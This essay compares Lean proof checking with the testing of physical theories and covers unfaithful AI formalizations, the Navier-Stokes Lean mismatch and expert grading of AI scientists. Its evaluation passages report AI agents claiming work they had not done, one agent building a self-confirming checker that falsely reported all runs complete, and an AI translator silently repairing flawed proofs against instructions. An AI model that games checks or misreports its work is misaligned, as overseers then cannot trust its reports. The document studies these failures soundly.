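The definition should require every divisor d of p to be 1 or p (and p to be greater than 1). As written, it only requires that there be some number d that is 1 or p if it divides p. The number 1 always qualifies, so every number counts as prime. This version is the most dangerous of the three because the theorem itself looks correct, and only someone who looks up `IsPrime` will notice the error.

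All three files compile, contain no `sorry` and use no unusual axioms. Every sound kernel would accept them, and would be right to, because the theorems are true.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a manual review of seven formalizations that an AI system had successfully produced from research articles. Three were unfaithful to the articles. One had a `sorry` in its central definition, another proved only one direction of an "if and only if", and the third trivialized the event and the probability measure that its theorem was about. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions a kinetic theory project in which Lean accepted a statement about a class of test functions that contained only the zero function. The statement therefore held trivially, and a human reviewer caught the mistake. The same survey cites a 2026 audit that found hundreds of defects in Lean benchmarks, including theorems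 with impossible conditions.

Some mismatches are hard to see even for people who are looking for them. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), most human reviewers approved a formal statement about an infinite sum that a later check in Lean showed to be unfaithful to the original text. The statement used Mathlib's `HasSum`, which for real numbers implies that the series still converges when every term is replaced by its absolute value. The original text made no such assumption. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so a theorem that assumes `HasSum` doesn't cover the first series.

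### How often do models get the statement wrong?

The measured rate of faithful formal statements depends on the model, the material and the method. In *Beyond Compilation*, the majority of reviewers judged 47 of 59 statements faithful and about a fifth not. *FormalEvolve* (2026) reports a stricter test, a manual review of statements that an automated judge had already approved. For each of three methods, 42 or 43 of 50 such statements were faithful.

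*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) reports a much lower rate of unfaithful formal statements for a strong recent model. The test uses problems with exactly one correct answer. If a prover can prove the formal statement with the answer 5 and also with the answer 7, the statement can't be faithful. Among 626 problems, the test flagged 1.8% of the statements GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, and open-weight models did worse. The true rate for GPT-5.6 Sol may be higher, since the test misses wrong statements that allow only one answer.

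*FaithformBench* (2026) applies a related idea to single steps of reasoning. It starts from steps that people have marked as valid and alters them to make wrong versions. If a prover can disprove the formal version of a valid step, or prove the formal version of a wrong one, the translation was probably unfaithful. A weak prover will miss some unfaithful translations, so the result is a lower bound on how many there are.

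Human labels can be wrong too. *Fyan* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing whole documents, reports a second review of 300 statements that earlier reviewers had labelled. The second review changed 56 of the labels. The earlier reviewers had accepted one statement that was false because it omitted the condition that a domain be connected. False formal statements are eventually noticed because nobody can prove them, so the harmful ones are those that are true but easier to prove than the original.

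### When the translator repairs the argument

Even when Lean accepts a proof of a faithfully stated theorem, the written proof that comes with it can be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They took the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and a bad proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The factoring is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. They asked ChatGPT to write the argument up in Lean. It returned a correct proof, which Lean accepted, but that proof used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead of the ones in the submitted argument.

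A Lean proof that compiles may not follow the written proof it was based on. The AI system uses the written proof only as a guide and keeps revising its Lean code until the code compiles. Nothing in that process tests whether the code follows the written reasoning, and if the written proof contains an error, the system can succeed only by finding another route.

The same problem affects the system in *LeanSide* (2026), which translates a student's proof into Lean step by step and gives feedback. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones, where students most need a check. A step with a small formal error often wouldn't compile, so the translator fixed it, although its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was mistaken.

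### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced that an internal system had proved that a solution can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that the equations can predict an infinite speed at some point. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean formalization, and Scientific American reported that the Lean certification "all but guarantees its correctness".

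The polynomial example comes from a comparison that Anders Hansen's group at Cambridge published on 6 October. The group found that the Lean code does not follow the written paper, and they document two differences in detail.

One difference lies in a lemma about a function F on a torus (a surface like that of a doughnut). The lemma bounds the solution of an equation, written N⁻¹F, by the size of F. The subscript Cʳ means that the size counts all derivatives up to order r:

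- in the paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ in Cᵐ ≤ constant × ‖F‖ in Cᵐ⁺⁴
- in Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ in Cᵐ ≤ constant × ‖F‖ in Cᵐ⁺⁵

The Lean version is weaker because it needs control over one more derivative of F. Its proof differs slightly from the paper's, which sums a series whose terms shrink like the inverse third power of a frequency. The Lean code uses the inverse fourth power, which requires the extra derivative.

The other difference is larger. Where the paper shows that two solutions are equal, its estimate of the pressure depends on one measure of the difference between the velocities. The Lean estimate also depends on how steeply that difference changes from place to place, and there is no simple way to turn one estimate into the other. The Lean argument also uses different standard inequalities. The researchers asked ChatGPT about both passages and it confirmed their suspicions, but they still had to compare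 the paper and the code by hand.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. In the Hindustan Times report *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs.

That reply is plausible, and if it is right, the main theorem is safe. But then the Lean code doesn't certify the paper, though many readers thought it did. A referee still has to check the paper's lemmas, and a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative bound can't cite Lean for it. Kevin Buzzard told a meeting at the Royal Society in late October that the AI laboratories are doing only one part of the job.

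The group also argues that no general procedure can translate mathematical prose faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. This result concerns all possible texts, so it rules out a perfect translator but doesn't stop people from settling what a particular paper means, as the comparison of the two passages shows.

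### What a human audit adds

OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 came with Lean formalizations of the main theorems, so reviewers could concentrate on the written arguments and on whether the statements matched. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) collects 18 chapter assessments that reviewers had written by 27 August. It distinguishes confirmed errors, gaps that nobody has filled, omissions that a reader can fill, and checks too shallow to support a verdict. For each result, it also compares the theorem in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript, and the achievement that OpenAI advertised.

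No confirmed errors remained in any main result. The most serious reservation concerns Chapter 8, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, while the other asked for major ones because they found some analytic passages too compressed to verify.

Chapter 6 shows that reviewers can also make mistakes. An early audit of this proof, about games played with quantum devices, found what looked like a reversed condition. The manuscript marked the probability of failure with a bar over a symbol, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the symbol appeared to mean the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula but didn't apply to the manuscript, and the authors withdrew it.

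Later research independently supported some of the results. Song proved a stronger version of the theorem in Chapter 7. If that proof is correct and uses the same definitions as OpenAI's, then OpenAI's version follows from it. Zhou found a separate counterexample to the conjecture in Chapter 4, but it is a single pair of groups, while OpenAI's formal theorem gives an infinite family.

The audit's favourable verdict deserves less weight than one from 18 independent reviewers, and Sienicki and Sienicki themselves warn against counting its 18 documents that way. Some chapters received a single report, and the reports differ greatly in depth. Sienicki and Sienicki also organized the project, wrote part of the record they evaluate, and disclose that AI helped with the article.

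### Keeping the statement honest

The most effective defence is to make the part people must read as short as possible. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured the length of that part for the same ten proofs. To judge whether the formal statements match the published claims, a person has to read 223 lines, or 0.263% of the released Lean code.

Those lines aren't easy to check, however. To confirm the statement about Connes's rigidity conjecture, a reader has to know the theory of von Neumann algebras, read Lean fluently and be willing to spend days on another organization's claim. According to OpenAI's records, no human expert in the field had checked this layer.

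Standard definitions further reduce the work of checking a statement. Everyone who has used Mathlib's `Nat.Prime` has helped scrutinize it, while readers have to check a home-made `IsPrime` from scratch. In the discussion he started, Rute argued for challenge files that import only Mathlib. Joseph Myers replied that this requires adding more definitions to Mathlib first. At the time, Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, relied on over 4,000 lines of supporting material that Mathlib lacked.

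When a new definition is unavoidable, its author can prove test lemmas, which are simple facts that must hold if the definition means what it should. Two obvious tests for a definition of "prime" are that 7 is prime and that 4 is not. The faulty `IsPrime` passes the first but fails the second, because 4 is provably prime under it. The vacuous theorem fails a simpler test, which is to show that some number meets all its conditions. The number 4 meets the conditions of the faithful statement. A weakened conclusion is harder to catch this way, but a reader can check the examples the proof supplies, and 10 = 2 + 8 reveals the problem because 8 is not prime.

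Test lemmas can only show that a definition is wrong. A definition of "prime" that correctly includes 7 and excludes 4 may still wrongly include 9, which is why Myers spoke of proving enough about a definition to be confident of its meaning.

For a whole paper, someone also has to match the intermediate results to the Lean code. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) introduces LeanTrail, a tool that looks for the Lean counterpart of each definition, lemma and theorem in a paper and traces whether the proof behind it is complete. A table of these matches for the Navier–Stokes paper would have directed readers to the lemma with the extra derivative, but someone would still have to decide whether two differently worded statements mean the same thing. Timothy Chow pointed out in Rute's discussion that this is much harder for an ordinary lemma in a preprint than for a famous conjecture, whose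 formal statement many people have already examined.

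## Why is there no such checker for a theory about the world?

Lean's kernel can verify a claim about infinitely many numbers because a proof is finite, and the definitions and axioms behind it are in files the kernel can read. Kepler's third law covers every planet that has circled the Sun or ever will, and nothing in a file determines how those planets move. Philosophers and computer scientists have given several reasons, some stronger than others, why no procedure could check such a law the way a kernel checks a proof.

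### Hume and the next planet

David Hume set out the basic argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) and again in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). People expect bread to nourish them tomorrow because it always has. Logic alone doesn't justify this expectation, since there is no contradiction in supposing that the next loaf will make everyone ill. Experience doesn't justify it either, because anyone who argues that such inferences have worked before, and so will work again, is making the same kind of inference.

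The argument is easy to make concrete for Kepler's law. Suppose astronomers had data only for Earth, at 1 AU, and Jupiter, at 5.205 AU. The following formula agrees with Kepler's at both distances, because one of the brackets is zero for each planet:

P² = a³ + (a − 1)(a − 5.205)

At 4 AU the extra term is 3 × (−1.205) = −3.615, so P² is 60.385 and the period is about 7.77 years, compared with 8 under Kepler's law. An accurate measurement at 4 AU would distinguish the two. But if the result matches Kepler's law, multiplying the extra term by (a − 4) produces a new rival that agrees with the law at all three distances, and the same method works after any finite number of measurements.

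Nobody takes these rivals seriously, because they are contrived and Kepler's formula is simple. Preferring the simple formula is sensible, but it relies on an assumption about nature that the measurements don't supply and a proof assistant can't. If Lean had a rule for concluding "true in all cases" from "true in the first forty", it could prove that n² + n + 41 is always prime, which is false when n = 40.

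The natural reply to Hume is that evidence can make a law probable without proving it. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a simple case in the 18th century. Suppose a claim has held in all n cases examined so far, and that beforehand we considered every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Then:

- the probability that the next case holds is (n + 1)/(n + 2)
- the probability that the next m cases all hold is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

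After eight planets have passed, the first formula gives a probability of 9/10 that the ninth will too. The second gives 9/109, or about 8%, that the next hundred will all pass, and this probability shrinks towards zero as m, the number of further cases, grows. On Laplace's assumptions, a law about infinitely many cases has probability zero no matter how many cases have passed.

Giving the law itself some starting probability produces a better answer. If we start with a 50% chance that the law is exactly true, and otherwise follow Laplace, eight successes raise it to 90%. But the 50% didn't come from observing the planets. A kernel could check the arithmetic, yet two reasonable people could start from different numbers and both pass the check. Hume's argument therefore leaves room for evidence to count, but it shows that reasoning from evidence needs a starting assumption that the evidence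 can't justify by itself.

People and machines also make a cruder version of the inference. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. One question was how to detect that new data no longer resemble what a model expects. The agent given this question tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signals would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a kind of "proof by example". The agent had raised much the same objection in its final review of its own paper.

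### Popper: half a checker?

Karl Popper accepted that no number of observations verifies a law, but argued in *Logik der Forschung* (1934, translated as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*) that science doesn't need verification. A universal law forbids certain observations, so one black swan contradicts the law that all swans are white, even though a million white swans don't establish it. Popper concluded that scientists should propose laws that forbid a lot and try hard to refute them. He called a law that survives these attempts "corroborated", which he distinguished from "probable".

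The refuting step is ordinary deduction, so Lean can check it:

```lean
theorem refuted (Theory Prediction : Prop)
    (derivation : Theory → Prediction) (failed : ¬ Prediction) : ¬ Theory :=
  fun t => failed (derivation t)
```

If a theory implies a prediction and the prediction is false, then the theory is false. This looks like a partial checker for empirical theories, one that can only reject them. It would work equally well whether a law came from Newton or a language model.

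The trouble is the assumption `failed`, which in Lean is a proof that the prediction is false. An astronomer can only judge that a measurement disagrees with the prediction by more than error can explain. Statistical methods can limit how often such judgments are wrong, given assumptions about the errors, but they can't turn them into proofs. Popper himself held that scientists accept reports of observations by agreement and can reconsider them later.

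In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) applied Popper's principle to three hypotheses about the effects of radiation on cells and patients. The hypotheses came from Kosmos, an AI system that analyses datasets, searches the literature and writes up what it finds. For each one, they tested whether the genes Kosmos chose predicted the outcome better than genes picked at random.

Their clearest positive result was for the gene CDO1, whose activity before irradiation correlated strongly (0.70) with one part of the response in 16 breast cancer cell lines. Only 0.39% of random genes correlated as strongly. They classed as false the hypothesis that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly through the protein p53. The correlation was slightly negative, and about three quarters of random gene sets had one at least as strong.

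"False" is too strong a word for the second result, because the test used only four cell lines. Four items have only 24 possible orders, so a perfect match or a perfect reversal would turn up by chance one time in twelve. The test could hardly have supported the hypothesis, so its result is weak evidence against it. The third hypothesis, a set of 12 genes meant to predict the return of prostate cancer, beat about 98% of random sets on one measure of performance but only about 63% on another. Nusrat and Nusrat called it ambiguous, though either measure alone would have led to a firmer verdict.

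### Which assumption failed?

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out a deeper problem in 1906. A theory on its own predicts almost nothing. To get from Newton's law of gravitation to a position in the sky, an astronomer also needs the masses of the bodies involved, a theory of how the telescope and the atmosphere bend light, and a list of everything that pulls on the planet. These are auxiliary assumptions, the further assumptions that turn a theory into a testable prediction. With one of them included, the Lean theorem has a weaker conclusion:

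```lean
theorem refutedTogether (Theory Auxiliary Prediction : Prop)
    (derivation : Theory ∧ Auxiliary → Prediction) (failed : ¬ Prediction) :
    ¬ (Theory ∧ Auxiliary) :=
  fun both => failed (derivation both)
```

The theory and the auxiliary assumption can't both be true. Nobody can strengthen this to `¬ Theory`, because a true theory with a false auxiliary assumption is consistent with the theorem's assumptions. The philosopher W. V. Quine went further in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), arguing that one can hold on to any statement by making large enough changes to one's other beliefs.

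Astronomers faced this choice twice in the 19th century. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each kept Newton's law and gave up the assumption that astronomers already knew of every large planet. Both calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle, observing from Berlin, found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had calculated.

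Mercury's orbit also differed from what the theory predicted. The point of the orbit closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and the pull of the other planets explains most of the movement. In 1859 Le Verrier reported an unexplained remainder of 38 arcseconds a century, which later astronomers corrected to about 43. An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree, so the discrepancy takes more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers spent decades searching for a planet there, which they called Vulcan. Several people reported seeing it, but nobody ever confirmed it.

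In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, accounts for the remainder without any extra matter. The closest point advances in each orbit by

Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the semi-major axis, and e the eccentricity, which measures how elongated the orbit is. For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.477 km. Mercury's semi-major axis is 57.9 million km and its eccentricity is 0.206, so the advance is about 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so the total advance over that time is 43 arcseconds.

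In 1859 the cases of Uranus and Mercury had the same logical form, since in each one Newton's law and a list of known bodies together gave a wrong prediction of the planet's motion. Le Verrier could not have used any rule of inference to work out that the list was at fault for Uranus and the law for Mercury.

Despite Duhem's point, scientists still have grounds for choosing which assumption to revise. Popper advised allowing only repairs that make new predictions, and Le Verrier's proposals of Neptune and Vulcan both met that standard. But this advice includes no rule for when to abandon a repair. After looking for Vulcan for twenty years without success, astronomers could reasonably give up, or reasonably suspect that it was small and lost in the Sun's glare. Quine's version makes the problem sound worse than it usually is, since scientists can test many auxiliary assumptions separately.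 For example, an astronomer who doubts a telescope can point it at stars with well-known positions.

Refutation can be nearly mechanical if somebody fixes the auxiliary assumptions in advance. King describes Adam, a robot built to study yeast genes. It held background knowledge and rival hypotheses in logical form, chose and ran experiments to tell them apart, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Adam's designers supplied the background knowledge. If that knowledge was wrong, or the right explanation wasn't among the hypotheses, rejecting hypotheses wouldn't have led to the truth.

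### Newton's law after Mercury

Newton's law of gravity still works for bridges, tides and most spacecraft, unless it is applied too close to a very massive body or the calculation needs too much precision. A theory's domain of validity is the range of conditions in which it is claimed or known to hold.

A mathematical theorem states its conditions, but a formal proof about physics may omit conditions that the physics depends on. Krippendorf and colleagues describe the particle in their kinetic-energy example as "nonrelativistic", meaning much slower than light. But the word appears in a comment, which Lean ignores, and the definition allows any velocity. At a tenth of the speed of light, ½mv² is about 0.75% too low, and at nine tenths it gives less than a third of the true kinetic energy. The Lean theorem that the energy is never negative also covers particles moving faster than light, which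 as far as anyone knows don't exist.

An author could add a condition that speeds stay below a tenth of the speed of light, but the size of the error at that speed comes from relativity. A physicist in 1850 had no reason to add such a condition and no way to work out the limit. Newton's law of gravity had passed its tests for about two centuries, including the prediction of Neptune's position, while it was already failing for Mercury by an amount that only very careful astronomy could detect. A theory that has never failed may likewise have limits that nobody has reached.

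### Fetzer's argument about programs

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer used a similar argument against computer scientists who hoped to prove programs correct. His article "Program Verification: The Very Idea", in *Communications of the ACM*, distinguished an algorithm, which is a logical object, from a program running on a machine, which is a physical process. A proof can show what an abstract machine would do, but we have to observe a physical computer to learn what it will do. Fetzer concluded that no proof could guarantee a program's performance.

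In 1994 users found that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. Someone could have proved a spreadsheet program correct by assuming that the processor divides as its manual describes. The proof would have been valid, but the spreadsheet would still have printed wrong numbers for those divisions.

The article caused an uproar. In March 1989 the journal printed a joint letter from ten computer scientists attacking both Fetzer and the editors who had published him. They complained that he had misrepresented their field, whose members didn't claim to prove things about physical hardware. The logician Jon Barwise responded more calmly in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* the same year. He treated the dispute as an example of a familiar question about applied mathematics, where theorems are about a model and whether the model fits the world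 is a separate matter.

Fetzer's logic was right, but as his critics said, it does little to undermine program verification. A proof rules out mistakes in the program, and engineers can deal with the hardware by other means. Proofs can also cover hardware design. Krippendorf and colleagues mention that engineers have used the theorem prover ACL2 to verify the arithmetic of commercial processors, though a speck of dust can still ruin an individual chip.

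The same argument is a much more serious problem for theories about nature. Engineers build a processor to match a specification, so they have good reason to expect the match before they test it. Nobody built the solar system to match Newton's equations, so we have no similar reason to expect a match there. The whole question for a physical theory is whether the physical thing follows the formal description, which is only a side issue for a program.

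### Don't people have to accept proofs too?

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had attacked program verification from the opposite side in 1979, in "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs". They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it, find simpler versions and use the result in their own work, not because the proof certifies itself, as outsiders imagine. Formal proofs of programs are long and dull, so nobody would put them through this process, and De Millo, Lipton and Perlis saw no reason to believe them.

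If they were right, theorems and theories would differ only in degree, since a community decides what to accept in both cases. Their argument also has a newer form. "The kernel accepted this file" is a report about an event in a physical machine, where a stray particle can flip a bit in memory. Believing the report requires expecting the computer to work as it has before, and Hume's objection applies to that expectation as much as to any other.

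The Riemann Hypothesis proof is close to the case that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had in mind. No human could read its 17 million lines, yet the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day. The prediction that nobody would believe such proofs has therefore failed. There was still a social process, but instead of reading the proof, people had argued over the short formal statement, written and attacked the kernels, and repeated the run on their own computers. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis could fairly point out that the Clay Mathematics Institute still wants two years of scrutiny.

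Proof checking and theory testing still differ in how they can go wrong. If Lean accepts a false theorem, the kernel has a bug, as in the Collatz case, the hardware made an error, or the axioms contradict each other. Somebody can find the fault, fix it and run the same file again. Newton's law passed its tests despite being false, and nothing had gone wrong in the testing. The astronomers measured carefully and calculated correctly, but the tests they could perform didn't cover the conditions where the law breaks down.

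Repeating a check also gives more assurance about a proof than about a theory. A proof checker's kernel examines every step, so a second run on another computer tests the entire claim again, and a random hardware fault is very unlikely to spoil both runs. Measuring Jupiter's period a second time makes an error about Jupiter less likely, but it doesn't test the theory's prediction for a body at 4 AU that nobody has measured.

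### Experts grade the claims of AI scientists

Because no kernel can check a theory about the world, developers of AI scientists ask people to judge how accurate their systems are. Kosmos is a good example because its reports are unusually easy to inspect, with every statement citing either code or a publication. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers.

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), including the system's developers at Edison Scientific, took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. They sorted the statements by origin and asked expert scientists to mark each as supported or refuted. The experts had to do their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

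| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis (interpretation of results) | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The synthesis figure is shaky, since changing two verdicts would have moved it by ten points. The pattern is still plausible. An expert can rerun an analysis or look up a paper, and these are the checks closest to verification. Synthesis statements, by contrast, are Kosmos's proposed interpretations of the results. For the data-analysis statements, "accurate" meant that the expert got the same answer, not that the result would hold in another group of patients or mice.

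In one run, Kosmos analyzed measurements of chemicals in the brains of mice, some of which researchers had cooled. Like an unpublished human analysis, it found that the main change was in the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and nine of its top fifteen chemicals matched. Kosmos then went further than the human analysis and ruled out that the cooled brains were making more of these building blocks from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data couldn't support this conclusion, because they recorded how much of each chemical was present and not how fast the brain was making it. Kosmos had in effect assumed that the rates could be inferred from the amounts, an auxiliary assumption that rerunning the code would never expose.

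Expert grading is also slow. An average Kosmos report contains three or four discoveries with about 25 claims each. At the measured accuracy, 15 to 20 of the claims would be wrong, and these are not marked in the report. Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

Human graders miss many errors when they are short of time. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) inserted false claims into an AI-written paper and gave reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers who had only the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 inserted errors each. Four others who could also question an AI auditor with access to the full research record found an average of 3.5 each. The study was tiny and run by the auditor's developers, and the errors were all of a kind that the record could expose. Queen and colleagues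 note that their experiments with AI auditors measure how well the auditors find errors in a research record, not whether the science is right.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) describes a larger evaluation that tries to save experts' time by asking them for their standards in advance. Ten scientists, most with present or past posts at US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, all of which an agent could carry out on a computer, and set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI agents attempted each one, and none of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions.

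The judge found that 114 papers failed an integrity check, often for basic reasons. Ninety papers didn't match their own code or protocol, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing, while six of the nine agents had no papers pass. One of those six, Claude Fable 5, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a checker that took its list of expected results from the same program, so the checker reported that all 41 runs were complete.

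The score of zero out of 135 is partly due to strict grading, since a paper failed if it missed a single item. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the items, GPT-6 Astra met the scientists' conditions for success on four of its 15 papers. A more serious problem is that GPT-6 Astra was also the judge that applied the experts' conditions. Its lead may well be real, but a different judge would make it more convincing.

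Kirgis and colleagues used human judges. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers reviewed the agents' attempts as they would a conference submission and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6. These reviewers weren't neutral, since they knew an AI had written the attempts and had their own answers to the questions. The AI reviewers that the agents consulted while working raised many of the same objections. That doesn't show that AI reviewers can replace the experts, since both attempts were bad and a reviewer who rejects everything would have looked just as perceptive.

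In a simulated laboratory, the designers write down the truth before any agent starts work, so a report can be compared with it. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) describes this comparison for 126 runs by AI agents, of which 43 produced correct reports, 69 produced plausible but wrong ones, six produced incomplete ones, and eight produced none. The sample deliberately included more failed runs than successful ones, so these counts don't give error rates. A language model compared the reports with the hidden truth, and the researchers changed one of the 29 borderline verdicts they checked by hand.

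## What does a formal derivation add to a physical theory?

The Lean theorem `refuted` takes a proof of `Theory → Prediction` as given. Physicists normally supply that proof as a derivation on paper, and a long derivation can contain mistakes. If someone drops a factor of two while deriving a predicted value, an experiment that contradicts the value is no evidence against the theory.

A proof assistant can check that a law follows from its assumptions. This is no reason to believe the assumptions. But when a prediction fails, a formal derivation rules out a mistake in the reasoning from assumptions to law and shows which assumptions could be wrong, because every assumption it uses has to appear somewhere in the code.

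### Kinetic energy in Lean

The particle that Krippendorf and colleagues use to separate verification from validation is simple enough to go through in full. With shorter names than theirs, the code is:

```lean
structure Particle where
  m : ℝ
  v : ℝ
  m_pos : 0 < m

noncomputable def kinetic (p : Particle) : ℝ := p.m * p.v ^ 2 / 2

theorem kinetic_nonneg (p : Particle) : 0 ≤ kinetic p := by
  have h := p.m_pos
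  unfold kinetic
  positivity
```

The first block defines a kind of object called `Particle`. To construct one, a user has to supply two real numbers, the mass and the velocity, and a proof that the mass is greater than zero. The next line defines the kinetic energy as mv²/2. The proof of the theorem takes the fact that the mass is positive, replaces `kinetic` with its formula, and calls `positivity`, a tactic for proving facts about signs. The mass is positive and a square is never negative, so the energy is at least zero.

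Without the line `m_pos`, the theorem is false and the proof fails, since a mass of −1 and a velocity of 1 would give an energy of −1/2. Few physicists would bother to mention that mass is positive, but in Lean the author has to state this or a similar condition.

The kernel does not check units, because `m` and `v` are bare numbers. A user could enter a speed in kilometres per hour and read the answer as joules without getting an error. The theorem is also a poor test of whether the formula is right, because it would still hold if the code had defined kinetic energy as mv², mv⁴ or 0, none of which is ever negative.

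### Hypotheses and axioms

A physical assumption can enter Lean in two ways. Here Kepler's third law is a hypothesis of a theorem:

```lean
theorem at_four_AU (P a : ℝ) (kepler : P ^ 2 = a ^ 3) (ha : a = 4) :
    P ^ 2 = 64 := by
  rw [kepler, ha]
  norm_num
```

For any numbers P and a, if P² = a³ and a = 4, then P² = 64. The law is part of the statement, where every user can see it. The alternative is to declare the law once with Lean's `axiom` command and use it freely afterwards:

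```lean
axiom kepler (P a : ℝ) : P ^ 2 = a ^ 3

theorem one_eq_zero : (1 : ℝ) = 0 := by
  have h := kepler 1 0
  norm_num at h
```

This axiom looks like Kepler's third law, but it applies to every pair of real numbers P and a, including pairs that aren't the period and semi-major axis of any planet. With P = 1 and a = 0, it gives 1 = 0.

If the assumptions contain a contradiction, they can be used to prove any statement. Suppose they yield both A and not-A, and take any statement Q. Since A holds, "A or Q" holds. But not-A also holds, so Q must hold. The same file could therefore prove both that energy is conserved and that it isn't.

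Krippendorf and colleagues advise against introducing physical assumptions as axioms, because a contradictory axiom can make worthless every theorem that uses it, directly or through other theorems. If the assumption is a hypothesis instead, a contradiction in it makes only the theorems that state it worthless.

Physics invites this kind of accident because physicists routinely use equations that aren't strictly true. For a pendulum that swings only a little, textbooks replace the sine of the angle θ by θ itself. Somebody who formalizes this as "sin θ = θ for all θ" has assumed a contradiction, since θ = π gives 0 = π. A safe version states the size of the error:

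|sin θ − θ| ≤ |θ|³/6

Replacing sin θ with θ at θ = 0.1 radians gives an error of at most 0.00017, and a formal derivation has to carry that bound through to its conclusion. Physicists don't usually write such bounds down, but formalization would require them to.

A theorem's hypotheses can also contradict each other, which makes the theorem vacuous, as in the version of Goldbach's conjecture with an impossible remainder. The conditions in `Particle` are consistent, because a mass of 1 and a velocity of 0 satisfy all of them.

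### Laws that hold by definition

A theorem can also carry an impressive name and have almost no content:

```lean
noncomputable def force (p : Particle) (acc : ℝ) : ℝ := p.m * acc

theorem newtons_second_law (p : Particle) (acc : ℝ) :
    force p acc = p.m * acc := rfl
```

The proof is `rfl` because the left side is, by definition, the right side, so no experiment could contradict the theorem above. Newton's second law has physical content when force is specified independently of the law. For example, a spring stretched by a distance x pulls with a force kx, where k measures its stiffness, and an experiment can test whether a weight of mass m on the spring accelerates at kx/m.

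Krippendorf and colleagues describe this as a common failure and would like software to detect it automatically. Such a lemma is harmless under a modest name like `force_def`, but it misleads when someone counts it among the laws a project has derived.

### A missing floor

Formalization has already exposed a mistake in a widely cited physics paper. The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs field, which gives elementary particles their masses and has two complex components (a doublet). A popular extension, the two-Higgs-doublet model, adds a second doublet. The model's potential assigns an energy to each combination of field values. If that energy could fall without limit, the theory would have no state of lowest energy, so physicists want to know which parameters make the potential stable, meaning its energy stays above some fixed value.

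In 2006 Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a test for this. They started from a potential of the form

V = K·J₂(k) + K²·J₄(k)

where K > 0 measures the overall size of the fields, and k, a vector of length at most 1, describes how the two fields relate to each other. One can think of k as a direction. According to the test, the potential is stable exactly when, in every direction, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative.

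In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) found an error in the 2006 result while trying to add it to a physics library. Every stable potential passes the test, but some unstable ones do too.

In any single direction that passes, the energy has a minimum, which is −J₂²/(4J₄) where J₂ is negative and 0 otherwise. But stability requires one lower bound that holds for all directions, and the minimums in different directions may be arbitrarily low.

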